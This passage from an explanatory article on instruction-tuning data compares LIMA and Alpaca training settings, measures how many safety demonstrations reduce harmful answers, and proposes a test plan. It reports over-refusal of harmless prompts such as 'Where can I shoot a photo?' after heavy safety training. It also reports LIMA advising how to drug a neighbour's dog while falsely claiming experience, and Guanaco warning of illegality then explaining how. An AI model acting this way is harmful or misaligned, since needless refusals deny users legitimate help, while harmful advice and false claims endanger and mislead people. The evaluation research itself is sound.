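| Mistral 7B | Longest Alpaca answers | 45 | 6 | 129 |

Excluding ties, the baseline setting won 84 per cent of the comparisons on LIMA's data with Llama 2. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the Alpaca answers beat LIMA's in only 62 per cent. Poor settings can therefore matter more than which of these datasets is used.

The Mistral rows show why using the same settings for both datasets isn't necessarily fair. Switching from the baseline settings to the alternative ones made little difference to the model trained on LIMA but greatly improved the one trained on Alpaca. Using the baseline for both would have put the Alpaca answers at a disadvantage.

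But the reversal described above was between poorly trained models, so it doesn't mean that the datasets are equally good. With 1,000 examples, batches of 256 and three epochs, the program updates the weights only about 12 times, compared with about 470 in LIMA's original training. Moon and colleagues say the Alpaca answers are arguably better under the settings that worked best for Llama 2, as Zhao and colleagues had found.

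They recommend finding good settings for each dataset before comparing the datasets. Judging is cheap, at $11.25 in all for GPT-4o to judge the Llama 2 models trained on the same data, but training so many models costs more. A developer should choose the settings on separate development prompts, because the best of 16 on the test prompts may have scored highest by luck. The choice should also take factual accuracy into account, because GPT-4o preferred models trained for 15 epochs, and training for that long can make a model forget facts.

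Other comparisons raise similar problems. *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng and Mihalcea, 2025) found that, contrary to earlier work, lower learning rates and fewer examples could improve a model's understanding of tables while preserving its general abilities. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) compared groups of examples with roughly equal numbers of tokens. Without this control, a dataset could appear better simply because it contains more text. The best predictor of a useful example was the response ratio, the share of the example taken up by the answer.

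### How many safety demonstrations are enough

The main safety question is whether the demonstrations cover the kinds of harmful request that users will make. LIMA, whose training data included only 13 full or partial refusals, answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely (a 95 per cent interval of about 63 to 91 per cent). It answered 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent safely (about 31 to 83 per cent), compared with 18 of the other 20.

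Zhou and colleagues noticed that LIMA was more likely to fail when the bad intent was only implied. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, and asked what would "look natural", LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Its answer included a claim to have used the drug on dogs before. Thirteen examples can cover only a few of the ways people disguise a harmful request.

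In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding more safety demonstrations to the training data. They trained LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. The harmful requests in these demonstrations came from people whom Anthropic had asked to provoke bad answers from a model. GPT-3.5 rewrote the requests and wrote the safe answers, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed.

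The researchers read 50 answers to malicious instructions from a model trained without safety demonstrations, and 44 were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 demonstrations, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The models' scores on general tests hardly changed. With 2,000 demonstrations, however, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless examples of this kind.

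These numbers may not apply to a dataset of a different size. Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 general examples, so the number of safety demonstrations and their share of the data rose together. Five hundred safety demonstrations made up about 2.4 per cent of the data. The same share of a LIMA-sized dataset would be about 25 examples, but the experiment doesn't show whether 25 would be enough or several hundred would still be necessary.

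Models whose demonstrations were all questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed harmful instructions more often than models whose demonstrations were instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Even a model trained without safety demonstrations usually rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it argued for the same claim when instructed to. A test that only asks for opinions would therefore make such a model look much safer than it is.

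Open Assistant is another example of how the answers in a dataset affect safety. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model trained on part of the volunteers' data, and found 24 of 50 answers unsafe, compared with 44 for Alpaca alone. Guanaco often warned that something might be illegal and then suggested how to do it, which fits the project's guidelines favouring warnings over blanket refusals. The comparison with Alpaca isn't controlled, though, because Guanaco also had an instruction in its prompt on how to behave.

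Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even if nobody intends it to. A safety result therefore applies to the version tested, and anyone who trains that model further needs to repeat the tests.

### A test plan

The test prompts should come from people who didn't write the training data and haven't discussed it with the people who did. Some of these prompt writers should be experts who can write difficult questions in their field and check the answers. The developer should remove any test prompt that closely matches a training example.

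Every test should include the base model with a good prompt, because URIAL showed how much a few worked examples can achieve without training. Suppose both models answer 500 factual questions. If the trained model is right on 40 that the base model gets wrong, and the base model is right on 25 that the trained model gets wrong, training has raised accuracy by 15/500, or 3 percentage points. With b = 40 and c = 25, the 95 per cent margin is approximately

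1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of questions. This gives about 3.2 points, so the true gain could be zero. The margin also covers only the choice of questions. If three training runs with different random seeds score 58, 62 and 66 per cent, a single run on a rival dataset that scores 64 hasn't shown that the rival is better. Both datasets need several runs, each with settings that suit it.

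The developer should score four things separately:

- **Instruction following:** requirements that a program or a careful reader can check, such as a word limit or a required heading.
- **Factual accuracy:** short questions with known answers, plus longer answers in which experts check each claim.
- **Refusals:** harmful requests alongside harmless ones that resemble them. The harmful requests should include questions, instructions and cases where the intent is only implied.
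- **Groups of users:** the same measures for each language or dialect, with prompts written by its speakers, and separate tests for bias.

Separate scores require many prompts. If a model handles 80 per cent of requests well in each of two dialects, testing 200 prompts per dialect gives a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points on the difference between them. As in an audit of training answers, ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a single failure, so doing this for ten kinds of harmful request would take about 3,000 prompts.

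Each result supports a limited claim by the dataset's publisher:

| Test | What a good result would allow the publisher to claim |
|---|---|
| Raters compare answers | People like these raters prefer the model's answers to prompts like these |
| Checkable instructions | The model follows the tested kinds of instruction at the measured rate |
| Factual questions and checked claims | The model reaches the measured accuracy on the tested subjects |
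| Harmful and similar harmless requests | This version refuses the tested kinds of harmful request, and wrongly refuses harmless ones, at the measured rates |
| Scores by group | Any gap between the tested groups is probably no larger than the upper limit of its interval |
| Several runs compared with the prompted base model | Training on the dataset added something that the prompt alone did not |
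| Several runs compared with a rival dataset, each with well-chosen settings | The dataset works better than that rival for this base model |

A publisher who wants to claim that a dataset works for language models in general would have to repeat these tests on several base models. Moon and colleagues' results for Llama 2 and Mistral show that even the best training settings can differ between models.
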